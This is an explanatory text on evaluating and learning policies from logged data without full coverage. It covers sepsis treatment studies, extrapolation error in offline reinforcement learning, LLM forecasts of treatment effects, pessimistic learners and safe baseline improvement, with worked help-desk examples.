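Some recent work studies what an analyst can still conclude without full coverage. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) estimate the ratio of how often each state and decision occurs under the target policy to how often it occurs in the log, when later rewards are discounted. They start with the initial states of episodes and repeatedly move the estimate one step forward under the target policy. The model must be able to represent the true ratio at least approximately, but the method does not need Bellman completeness.

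Where coverage fails, the log doesn't determine the ratio. One approach is to stop counting rewards at the first uncovered step. If rewards are never negative, the value the policy earns before that step is a lower bound on its full value. A separate model has to estimate where coverage ends, so the bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

In the help desk example, such a bound loosens quickly. For a single decision, a policy that repairs 90 per cent of the time and sends a replacement otherwise has a guaranteed success rate of 0.54, above the desk's current 0.511. In an episode of three decisions, the log contains no evidence about anything after the first replacement, because the replacement may change what happens next. Without discounting, the successes before it add up to 0.60 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 1.46, less than the desk's current 1.53. For ten decisions, the bound is 3.5 and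 the desk's current total is 5.1. The policy is better than current habits at every length, but the bound is too low to show this for episodes longer than two decisions.

### Treating sepsis

The best-known test of these methods on real records is in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a system on about 17,000 intensive-care stays and tested it on about 79,000 from another American database. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted patients' readings into 750 states, and combined five dose levels for each of the two treatments into 25 possible actions.

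The study reported that the learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions, and that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system would have recommended. The doses may not explain the difference in deaths, since doctors may depart from the usual doses mainly for patients who are already doing badly.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) asked how many patients such an estimate depends on. Three of them had helped develop the sepsis system, so this was partly self-criticism. Because the weights for each decision are multiplied together, a patient contributes to the estimate only to the extent that their whole course of treatment agrees with the new policy.

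Some invented figures show the scale. Take 4,000 test patients, each with three days of treatment, which makes 18 decisions. For a policy with one recommended dose in each state, the effective sample size depends on how often doctors choose that dose:

| Chance of agreement at each step | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | below 1 |

With 25 possible actions, 90 per cent agreement between the policy and the doctors is plausible mainly where the policy recommends what doctors nearly always do, and there it can improve little on their care. A policy that differs from the doctors often enough to save many lives may leave the analyst with only a handful of patients to evaluate it on, even in a database of thousands. Gottesman and colleagues also asked whether the records contain everything the doctors acted on, which a larger database would not settle.

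The more recent *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) examined only when, if ever, to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. It used hourly records, so an episode could have far more time steps than in the earlier study, but a policy for starting one drug is much simpler than a policy for dosing two.

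This makes the overlap much better. Before the drug starts, the policy usually waits, as doctors do, so those hours change the weight little. In another invented calculation, doctors start the drug with a probability of 3 per cent in each hour. A policy of starting it in the fourth hour then matches the treatment of 0.97³ × 0.03 of patients, or about 270 in 10,000, which is a small share but enough to make some estimate possible.

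Kalimouttou and colleagues learned their rule from about 3,600 patients at five Californian hospitals and checked it on about 10,000 others, most of them from hospitals elsewhere in the United States. One check used self-normalised importance weights and estimated a higher expected reward for the rule than for the doctors' decisions. The other compared patients by whether their doctors had acted as the rule recommends. After adjusting for recorded differences, it found that the odds of dying in hospital were about 19 per cent lower when doctors had done so (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 9 to 27 per cent).

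The narrower choice, the outside hospitals and the two methods of checking make this considerably stronger evidence than the 2018 study. Both checks still depend on the records containing every important reason for starting the drug. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. Its estimated benefit for the many patients whom doctors left untreated therefore comes from similar patients whom they did treat. A randomised trial of the rule would test that benefit directly.

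### Replaying one agent's conversations to judge another

When a company replays logged conversations to compare a new language-model agent with the old one, the customers' logged messages may not fit the new agent's replies. Suppose agent A has handled 10,000 support conversations and an analyst replays them with agent B in A's place. The first customer message poses no problem, because it doesn't depend on the agent. But if A replied by asking for an order number and B asks whether a light is blinking, the customer's next logged message is still an order number. The log contains no answer to B's question, and the rest of it doesn't show how the conversation with B would have gone.

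An analyst can instead show B each logged conversation up to some turn and score only its next reply. This measures how well B replies in situations that A created, which differ from those B would create. On its own, B might have missed a fault that A diagnosed earlier in the conversation, or avoided annoying a customer whom A annoyed.

Importance weights cannot fix this. Suppose B would choose each word of A's logged reply with probability 0.9. It would then produce the same 50-word reply about once in 200 attempts, and match two such replies in a row about once in 38,000. Weighting by visited states doesn't help either, because the state of a conversation is its whole history and only one path leads to it. Merging replies that mean the same thing improves overlap, but the analyst must then assume that wording never affects what the customer does next.

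Liu and Xiong, whose program decides which AI agent to call next, have better conditions than most analysts because they know the exact probabilities of the program's choices. The agents it calls also stay the same, so they add nothing to the weights. However, the state is the task plus the full record of earlier calls and outputs, and an episode's weight is still a product of one ratio per decision. Liu and Xiong therefore limit each update so that no probability changes by more than a chosen fraction η. With 20 decisions, the largest possible weight is about 6.7 for η = 0.1 and about a million for η = 1. Each round also collects new episodes under the current policy, both for training and for checking the update.

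Logged conversations are more useful when the other side can respond again. If B sends a different query to a database or writes different code for a test suite, the analyst can run it as a new trial and get a real result. Customers can't respond again in a conversation that ended months ago, so to judge B on its own conversations, the analyst has to let it talk to new customers or have a model write the old customers' answers.

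## What happens when a model guesses the missing outcomes

A company that can't test its new agent on past customers can use a model to simulate their replies. Reward models fill the same kind of gap for single decisions by predicting a reward even for actions that nobody took. The prediction looks the same whether it is based on thousands of cases or none.

Suppose an analyst at the invented help desk notices that a straight line fits success equally well against the staff time an action takes and against the money it costs.

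| Action | Staff minutes | Cost in euros | Logged success rate | Line on minutes | Line on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 5 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | 10 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Call-back | 15 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 20 | 60 | none | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both lines fit the log perfectly, and their predictions for replacement differ by 50 percentage points. The line on minutes happens to be right, but the analyst can't tell without any replacement tickets. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because it corrects a model using only its errors on logged cases.

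### Picking the highest prediction

A wrong guess about one action's outcome is a modest problem if the analyst is evaluating only that action, but a larger one if a learner compares guesses for many actions and chooses the action with the highest guess.

Give the desk ten untried responses instead of one. Their true success rates are scattered around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model's predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, which average out to zero, and both quantities follow a normal distribution. If the analyst names one of the ten in advance, the model's prediction for it is right on average. The highest of the ten predictions averages 0.67, however, and the action it belongs to works only 53 per cent of the time. With more untried actions, the gap widens although the model is equally accurate throughout:

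| Untried actions | Highest prediction | True rate of the action chosen | True rate of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Suppose the desk already knows that call-backs work 70 per cent of the time. In about 31 per cent of cases, the highest of the ten predictions is above 70 per cent, and the learner abandons call-backs. In those cases, the replacement it picks has an average predicted success rate of 75 per cent and an average true rate of 55 per cent.

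If the model rates an action too low, the learner ignores it and at most misses an opportunity, but if the model rates an action too high, the learner chooses it. Rarely taken actions cause a similar problem. More tickets of the old kind shrink the errors for these actions, but not for the ten untried ones.

An analyst who knew the spread of the true values (0.05) and of the model's errors (0.10) could correct the predictions. Only a fifth of the variance in the predictions is real, since 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2. Shrinking each prediction's distance from 0.50 to a fifth of its size would lower the highest prediction from 0.67 to 0.53, and the learner would stay with call-backs. But measuring the model's errors on untried actions requires trying some of those actions.

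### Estimates trained on other estimates

In sequences of decisions, these errors also reach actions that the log covers well. Many methods of offline reinforcement learning estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They train the estimate towards

r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the state that followed, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 for later rewards. Only r comes from the log. The rest is the model's own estimate of what the best next action would earn, and the best-looking next action may be one that nobody has taken. Researchers call this training on one's own estimates bootstrapping.

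In an invented example, a desk has always refunded, with a success rate of 0.50. Each customer's device fails three times whatever the desk does, and at every failure the model estimates success rates for ten untried responses, with fresh errors like those above. At the third failure, the learner's plan has an estimated value of 0.67 successes and a true value of 0.53. Without discounting, the target for a refund at the second failure is then 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17, which is 0.14 too high even if the log holds thousands of such refunds with correctly recorded rewards. At the first failure, the plan's estimated value is 2.02 successes and its true value is 1.60.

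If an estimate is too high by the same amount at every decision, the error over a long sequence grows to 1 / (1 − γ) times that amount, or 100 times for γ = 0.99. Neural networks can make this worse because they store the estimates for similar situations in shared parameters. Raising the estimate for one action can also raise the estimates for its neighbours, which are then used to compute the next round of targets.

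When a model keeps its estimates in a plain table, updating one entry doesn't directly change the others, but the model also can't learn about actions missing from the log. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that such a model, trained on a fixed log, converges to the best policy for an altered world. In that world, every missing action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the starting estimate the programmer entered. If replacements were missing from the log, a desk would never send one if their starting estimate were 0, and would always send one if it were 1.

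### The acting agent and the reading agent

Fujimoto and colleagues gave the name extrapolation error to unrealistic value estimates for combinations of state and action that the log lacks. To see how much damage it does, they trained a standard algorithm called DDPG, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The learner never controlled the robot during training, and it learned from three different logs of a million steps each:

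- the full training history of another agent, with a lot of random noise added to its actions so that the log would be varied;
- the history of another agent with less noise, where both agents trained on the same records at the same time;
- the actions of an agent that had already mastered the task.

In all three tests, the learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the log. When the two trained side by side, the gap appeared in every trial, even though they used the same algorithm and data. The learner trained on the expert's records soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, because the network assigned them high values. Its value estimates diverged, while those of an agent that chose its own actions stayed stable.

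An agent that can act in its environment makes extrapolation errors too, but when it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can even be useful, since they lead the agent to situations it knows little about. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try the actions it overrates, so its errors go uncorrected. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the comparison to several Atari games, with logs from a single policy, and found that the algorithms of the time did worse than that policy.

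Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this failure more closely in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They based their design on a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten that steered developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues trained two copies of a game-playing network. The active copy played Atari games for 200 million steps and learned from its own play. The passive copy received the same batches of data in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it. Across 57 games, the passive copy generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active copy. After 100 million steps, the two copies' top-rated actions differed in more than 75 per cent of the states that the active copy visited.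 In about 12 of the games, the passive copy greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

Several variations narrowed down the cause:

- The researchers trained the passive copy on targets that came entirely from the active copy's estimates. The overrating disappeared, but the gap in performance shrank only a little. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem without being its root.
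- When the active copy chose more of its actions at random, the passive copy came closer to it. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, presumably because it adds no new actions to the log.
- A longer history of past play slowed the passive copy's decline without preventing it.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive copy worse.

In one variation, the researchers trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original. The two policies were identical at first, and the copy kept training on data from the original's play. In all but the easiest games, the copy soon got much worse, even when the researchers dropped bootstrapping and trained it on the scores that had actually followed each action. Its estimates for the usual actions were accurate, but its estimates for unusual actions drifted, and occasionally one rose high enough that the copy chose that action.

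The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive copy's training data came from its own play, and it vanished at 50 per cent.

These results concern one family of algorithms with no safeguard against extrapolation. In 2020, Agarwal and others had obtained strong results from complete records of Atari training runs. Those logs held 200 million steps, while the passive copy learned from the latest million, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that size explains the difference in results. A full training history also contains the play of many successive policies, good and bad, so it usually has more variety than a competent professional's records.

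### What can justify a guess

A prediction about an untried action is justified if something links that action to cases in the log. Analysts have proposed several such links, which differ in how much they let us infer and how fully we can check them against the log.

The most generous assumption is that the reward model has the right form. If success rose in a straight line with staff time, the three logged success rates would determine the fourth exactly, and a longer log would make the estimate as precise as needed. An analyst can reject a form that does not fit the logged actions. If repairs had succeeded 75 per cent of the time, for example, neither line in the table would have fit. But a good fit does not rule out other forms that fit equally well, and Khan and colleagues call the assumption that a model extrapolates accurately "strong and unverifiable".

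Their own assumption is weaker. They suppose that the average reward of an action can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two contexts. This gives a range instead of a number. For a case without overlap, the lower limit is the highest value of

estimated reward of a covered case − L × distance to that case

over all the covered cases, and the upper limit is the lowest value of the same expression with a plus sign. Other uncovered cases add nothing, because a route through them is never shorter than the direct one.

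In another invented variant, the desk sends replacements only for devices up to two years old, and these work 80 per cent of the time at every age in that range. The possible success rates for older devices depend on L:

| Largest change in success rate per year of age | Device aged 4 | Device aged 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.20 to 1 |
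| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If repairs work 60 per cent of the time at any age, replacing a four-year-old device is the better choice as long as success changes by less than 0.10 a year. The manager can ask an engineer whether that is plausible. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L to see how much a conclusion depends on it. The log can show that a value of L is too small, for instance if success already falls from 0.90 to 0.80 within the first two years, but not that it is large enough, because devices might start to fail suddenly at age five. In two partly simulated tests, Khan and colleagues obtained valid bounds that were tighter than those without smoothness. The original desk never sent anyone a replacement, so it has no covered case from which to apply smoothness across contexts.

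#### Shared features of actions

Films belong to genres, and a recommender that has never shown a certain thriller may have shown many others. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, use this to replace the weight for an action with a weight for its features:

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, μ)

where e stands for the features and p(e | x, π) is the probability that policy π produces them in context x. In their example, the target policy takes an action 20 per cent of the time that the logging policy never takes. Every feature of that action also occurs with logged actions, so all the weights are finite, and the largest falls from 4 to 1.5.

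The resulting estimate is unbiased if every feature combination that the target policy produces occurs in the log and the action affects the reward only through its features. An analyst who knows the untried action's features can check the first condition. Saito and Joachims concede that the second is hard to verify.

At the help desk, repair and replacement both leave the customer with a working device. If that shared feature were all that mattered, the 900 repair tickets could also be used to estimate the rate for replacement, giving 0.60. The true rate is 0.80, perhaps because a new device lasts longer than a repaired one. Adding "the device is new" to the features would capture this difference, but no logged action would have the same combination of features, so overlap would fail again. Features must be coarse enough that untried actions share them with logged ones, but detailed enough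 to capture an action's whole effect on the outcome.

An analyst can compare logged actions with the same features. If their success rates differ, the features leave something out, but the untried action may still be an exception even if the rates match. Good features are also hard to write by hand, so *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the inner layers of a reward model trained on the log. For an action with no log entries, such a model can rely only on the analyst's description of it.

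#### Earlier records of the same case

*DOLCE* uses contexts from earlier points in time. Overlap can hold given an earlier context even when it fails given the current one. Suppose doctors never give a certain drug to patients whose blood pressure today is low. Among patients who had the same reading yesterday, some have low pressure today and some don't, so the log contains both treated and untreated patients with that history.

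*DOLCE* starts with a reward model and corrects it by the average error among treated patients with the same history. In an invented example, half of the patients with a given reading yesterday have low pressure today. The model predicts that 40 per cent of the low-pressure patients and 70 per cent of the others would recover with the drug. In the log, 80 per cent of the others recovered with the drug, so the model's prediction for them is 10 points too low. *DOLCE* adds 10 points to both predictions and estimates that 65 per cent of the whole group would recover if treated.

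That is right if, among patients with the same reading yesterday and the same treatment, the model's error doesn't depend on today's reading. The model can be wrong, as long as it is equally wrong for both kinds of patient. If only 30 per cent of the low-pressure patients would recover with the drug, the correct figure is 55.

The method scores how much the model's errors vary among patients with the same history and treatment, and it favours the earlier time points with the lowest scores. But the log has no treated patients with low pressure today, so the score measures variation only among other patients. It can be perfect even if the assumption fails for the patients it leaves out.

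#### Somebody else's log

An action missing from one place's logs may be common in another's. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) combines logs from several hospitals, countries or groups of users. The method splits an action's average reward into a part that similar places share and a part specific to each place. It estimates the shared part from weighted outcomes in the similar places and the specific part with a reward model. Overlap then has to hold only for the places taken together, so the method can evaluate an action that is new to the place where it would be used.

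The remaining error is the difference between the model's average error in the source logs and its error at home. If the model rates replacements 15 points too low at the other desk and 5 points too low at this one, the corrected estimate is 10 points too high. An analyst can compare the two desks on refunds and repairs, which both have tried, but applying the same difference to replacements is again an assumption. Still, this is the only one of these approaches that uses outcomes of an action missing from the home log, and a manager would probably trust 5,000 replacements at a similar desk more than any line through three points. In tests on a recommendation data set, the method did better than the alternatives, especially when the home log was small and had no entries for many actions.

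### Guesses from language models

A language model can also estimate how well replacements work. Its estimate draws on text about other people's refunds, repairs and replacements. This resembles transferring results from other logs, except that nobody can list those logs or say how much each one influenced the estimate. Using the estimate means assuming that the patterns in that text also apply at this desk. The desk's own log can't confirm this for replacements, but researchers can test such predictions against experiments whose results the model has not seen.

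Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans of trials that economists had registered before running them. The models had no internet access, and she compared their forecasts with the effects reported in papers that appeared after each model's knowledge cut-off. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 forecasts from 21 papers. She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, and half of the forecasts were within 0.053 of the reported effect. For a success rate near 50 per cent, that is less than 3 percentage points.

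The average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect of the other papers. Part of each error comes from chance variation in the trials themselves. Where Vivalt could subtract that variation, the error was 0.015 for the model and 0.032 for the average of the other papers. The models also gave ranges that should contain 80 per cent of the results, and for five of the six models the ranges contained between 75 and 83 per cent.

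This is much better evidence than a model's fit to a log, because the forecasts concern treatments whose results were unknown. But it has limits for someone considering an untried action. Vivalt's main sample keeps only 1,459 of more than 14,000 candidate questions, since most had no clear counterpart in the papers. The sample also favours trials with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. She can't fully rule out that some results had leaked into the training data, although the models still beat the average of the other papers when she removed the papers they had forecast best.

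Older and smaller models did much worse on a different task. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, simulated each participant's answers. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as predictions from two ordinary regressions. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions.

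Li and Ji then chose between ways of prompting the models as an analyst with only a log would have to, by checking the fit to 5,093 people who had received no treatment. The prompt that fitted best made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error on actual behaviour rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt improved the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations, but it did not consistently fit the untreated group better. As with the refund tickets at the help desk, closely matching the untreated group's outcomes is poor evidence about what another action would do.

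Part of the problem was that the models linked behaviour too closely to opinion. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. When the link is too strong, a treatment that changes opinions also appears to change behaviour.

Training on experiments may help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on answers from 210 studies with about 400,000 participants. On studies not used in training, the distribution of its answers was 26 per cent closer to that of real people after training. But this measures how realistic the answers are, which Li and Ji found only weakly predicts how accurate the estimated effects are.

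Choosing actions case by case also requires knowing for whom each action works. According to the literature review in *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its training data may have included some of the original results, which would make these figures too favourable. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested models that predict people's judgements from a language model's numerical representation of the task description. Under new experimental conditions, the predictions could be wildly wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship, and standard validation did not reveal these errors.

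Selection remains a problem even for good forecasts. In Vivalt's sample, a line fitted through GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and the reported effects has a slope of 0.86. If that held for the help desk, a response with a forecast gain of 30 points would deliver about 26 on average, a far smaller shortfall than in the ten-action example, where the equivalent slope was 0.2. But Vivalt's slope comes from comparing many different studies and outcomes, and part of the model's skill may be in distinguishing outcomes that are easy to change from those that are hard to change. A manager who compares ten responses to the same kind of ticket needs the model to rank those responses correctly. The slope may also be lower for actions that a learner invents itself, since researchers had thought every treatment in Vivalt's sample promising enough to test.

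## Learning only what the log supports

A learner can overrate actions that the log doesn't contain, so a common approach is to keep its choices close to those in the log. Some methods restrict only the actions that nobody took, while others also discount actions that the log contains only a few times.

### Four ways to treat an unsupported action

Sachdeva and colleagues, who proved the bias theorem for the inverse propensity estimator, also compared four remedies for single decisions:

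- Forbid unsupported actions. The analyst sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others, so "repair 70 per cent, replace 30 per cent" becomes "always repair".
- Score them at the worst possible reward.
- Score them with a reward model.
- Cap them. The learner may give unsupported actions at most a chosen share of its decisions.

The cap is easier to apply than it sounds, because the average importance weight falls short of 1 by exactly the unsupported share. A learner can therefore control that share using only the logged propensities. In practice, Sachdeva and colleagues add a constant k to every logged reward, train with the inverse propensity estimator, and try several values of k until the share is acceptable. After this shift, the estimator's average for a policy is

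reward from supported actions + k · (1 − unsupported share)

Apart from a constant shared by all policies, this is the reward from supported actions minus k times the unsupported share, so it ranks policies as if every unsupported action earned −k. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the invented help desk's rewards treats replacements as if they worked half the time. The cap is therefore also a guess about the missing reward, with the same value for every unsupported action.

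To choose k without new trials, the researchers build a policy from the rarest actions in the log, allow no importance weight above 100, and use the policy's estimated value in place of the missing rewards. At the help desk, this is the policy of always calling back. Its average estimate is 0.70, and would be the same even if replacements never worked.

The table shows these scores for the policy that repairs 70 per cent of tickets and replaces the rest. That policy's true value is 0.66. The two reward models are the straight lines fitted earlier to staff time and to cost.

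| Treatment of replacements | Success rate assumed for them | Average estimate for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | none | 0.60, since it becomes "always repair" |
| Worst reward | 0 | 0.42 |
| Model based on staff time | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Model based on cost | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Value of the rarest logged actions | 0.70 | 0.63 |

### The image and credit-card experiments

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where a policy picks a class and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. They also used credit-card records of 28 numbers each, with 20 as the context and the other eight as the rewards of eight possible actions. The logging policy was a neural network whose choices the researchers made increasingly concentrated, which left more actions out of the log.

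Forbidding unsupported actions did badly on both data sets, even though it removes the bias completely. Sachdeva and colleagues conjecture that the ban often excludes the best action. Suppose the logging network never chose the label "truck" for a certain photograph but did for many similar ones. Without a ban, a learner can apply what it learned from the similar photographs to this one. Extra training data improved this method least, presumably because more data can't restore an excluded action. At the help desk, a ban would do less harm, because nobody ever sent a replacement for any ticket, so the log has no similar cases to learn from.

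Assigning unsupported actions the worst reward usually worked better than banning them, but not as well as the other remedies. The cap and the doubly robust estimator did well on both data sets. On the photographs, the learner with a cap was 88.4 per cent accurate when 43 per cent of actions were unsupported, and 84.7 per cent accurate when 81 per cent were. The best possible choice of k would have given 85.2 per cent in the second case.

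The researchers then made the reward model worse by training it on fewer and fewer input features. Every method that used the model, including doubly robust estimation, lost a lot of accuracy. The cap was unaffected because it doesn't use a model. On the credit-card records, the model seemed better at ranking actions than at predicting their exact rewards. It did better alone than when it filled in rewards only for unsupported actions, presumably because the combination mixes predicted rewards with real ones.

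Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the cap, especially when the reward model may be wrong. Their evidence comes from two data sets in which similar contexts provide information about each other. It doesn't show that a cap can identify a good action that the log lacks in every context.

### Pessimism

These remedies concern actions with a propensity of zero, but they don't distinguish between an action with 100 logged cases and one with 9,000. A pessimistic method accounts for this difference by rating each action by a low estimate of its reward, which falls further below the average when data are scarce. It then picks the action with the highest such estimate.

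A simple version subtracts two standard errors from the average. Suppose the help desk's sample averages happen to equal the true success rates:

| Action | True success rate | Low estimate, 1,000 tickets | Low estimate, 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.50 | 0.467 | 0.489 |
| Repair | 0.60 | 0.497 | 0.567 |
| Call-back | 0.70 | 0.410 | 0.608 |
| Replacement | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

With fewer than about 490 tickets, the learner stays with refunds. With 1,000 it picks repair, because ten call-backs are too few to rely on. It switches to call-back at about 3,500 tickets, so it picks call-back with 10,000. It never picks replacement, because the log has no data on replacements and their success rate could be as low as 0, however many other tickets the desk collects.

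Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show why the plain average is risky even when the log comes from someone who nearly always acts well. In their example, the best action always earns 0.5, and every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose a log has 490 cases of the best action and one case each of ten others. At least one of the ten will have earned 1 about 94 per cent of the time, and a learner that picks the highest average will then choose an inferior action and lose half the achievable expected reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a pessimistic learner, which subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of cases grows. In this log the penalty is about 0.10 for the best action and 2.16 for an action with a single case, so the pessimistic learner always picks the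 best action.

### The guarantee and its limits

The argument for pessimism is short. Call the amount that the learner subtracts from an action's average its margin, and suppose that every true success rate is within one margin of the average. Then, for any action a,

true rate of the chosen action ≥ its low estimate ≥ low estimate of a ≥ true rate of a − 2 × margin of a

The middle inequality holds because the learner chose the action with the highest low estimate, and the other two follow from the definition of the margin. The chosen action therefore falls short of a by at most twice a's margin. With 10,000 tickets, the margin for repair is 0.033, so the learner will choose an action that works at least 53 per cent of the time, even with no prior information that repair is good.

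The other actions' margins do not matter here, but they do for a learner that picks the highest average. Its shortfall also depends on the margin of the action it picks, which may have only one lucky case in the log.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner can compete with "any covered target policy", so it does about as well as the best policy that the log covers, even if a better policy exists outside the log's coverage. Its shortfall from the best action shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nμ), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the length of the log and μ is the propensity of that action.

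The guarantee leaves out several things a manager might want:

- It doesn't help with replacements. The margin of an untried action is the whole range of rewards, so a shortfall of twice that margin rules out nothing.
- It doesn't account for confounding, since the margins measure only chance. In the variant of the help desk with handy customers, the low estimate for repair would be 0.81, but the true rate is 0.60.
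- It doesn't promise an improvement on current practice. With fewer than 490 tickets, the pessimistic learner would refund everyone and succeed half the time, slightly less often than the desk's current 0.511.

### When pessimism has no advantage

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared a pessimistic learner with a neutral one, which picks the action with the highest average, and an optimistic one, which adds a margin to each average instead of subtracting it. They assumed that the log has at least one case of every action. Under that assumption, the worst-case shortfall of all three learners is as small as any method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. Every method has a worst-case shortfall at least proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of cases of the least-tried action. No adjustment to that action's average can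 reveal whether it is the best or the worst.

The learners do perform differently in particular worlds. Pessimism does well if the log has many cases of at least one good action. Optimism does well if the log has many cases of every bad action, because the learner can then eliminate them and try what is left. The invented help desk is the second kind of world. With 1,000 tickets and the averages in the table, a neutral learner would pick call-backs and succeed 70 per cent of the time, while a pessimistic learner would pick repairs and succeed 60 per cent of the time. An optimistic learner would send everyone a replacement, which works 80 per cent of the time here but would fail every time if replacements never worked.

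Pessimism is probably better than optimism in more situations than the reverse. Xiao and colleagues considered a log in which a random half of the actions have very many cases and the rest have one each. With two actions, the guarantee for pessimism is better than the one for optimism half the time, but with ten it is better at least 99.6 per cent of the time. In their simulations, which measured actual results instead of guarantees, pessimism was also best in nearly all cases once there were many actions. The calculation of the guarantees assumes that how often people took an action is unrelated to how good it is. If staff tended to choose good actions, pessimism would look even better, and if they had the help desk's habits, it would look worse.

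They also prove that no method can come close to the best achievable result in every world, because any learner that does very well in one world falls far behind some other learner in another. Pessimism does better than the alternatives under a different standard, which compares a learner's shortfall with how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the log. Choosing that standard means giving the most weight to worlds in which the log contains good evidence about the best action.

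Sometimes the learner does not even need averages. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the staff take the best action more than half the time, the error of a learner that copies the most common action shrinks exponentially with the length of the log. If the best action's share is 80 per cent, for instance, 100 cases make the chance of copying the wrong one less than one in a billion. If its share is below half, copying can fail however long the log is, and the help desk would go on sending refunds. A very large penalty makes the pessimistic learner copy the most common action, and a very small one makes it neutral. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single context, no setting of their penalty is best both when the best action's share is above half and when it is below. With two or more contexts, this conflict disappears and a pessimistic learner is close to optimal in both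 situations.

### Improving on a baseline safely

A manager may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best policy. Safe policy improvement starts from the current policy, called the baseline, and changes it only where the data justify doing so.

One way is to test each candidate policy against the baseline and keep the baseline until the candidate's low estimate exceeds it. At the help desk, the low estimate for repair passes the current 0.511 at about 1,350 tickets, assuming the averages equal the true rates and ignoring the small uncertainty in 0.511. This test avoids the pessimistic learner's mistake of refunding everyone, but it accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole.

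Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes proposed a finer rule called baseline bootstrapping. An analyst chooses a minimum number of cases. If an action has fewer cases than that in a given situation, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline did. The learner gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimate among the other actions. With 10,000 tickets and a minimum of 200, the help desk would keep calling back 1 per cent of customers, send no replacements and repair everything else. That policy works 60.1 per cent of the time. With a minimum of 50, the 100 call-backs would be enough, and the desk would call everyone back.

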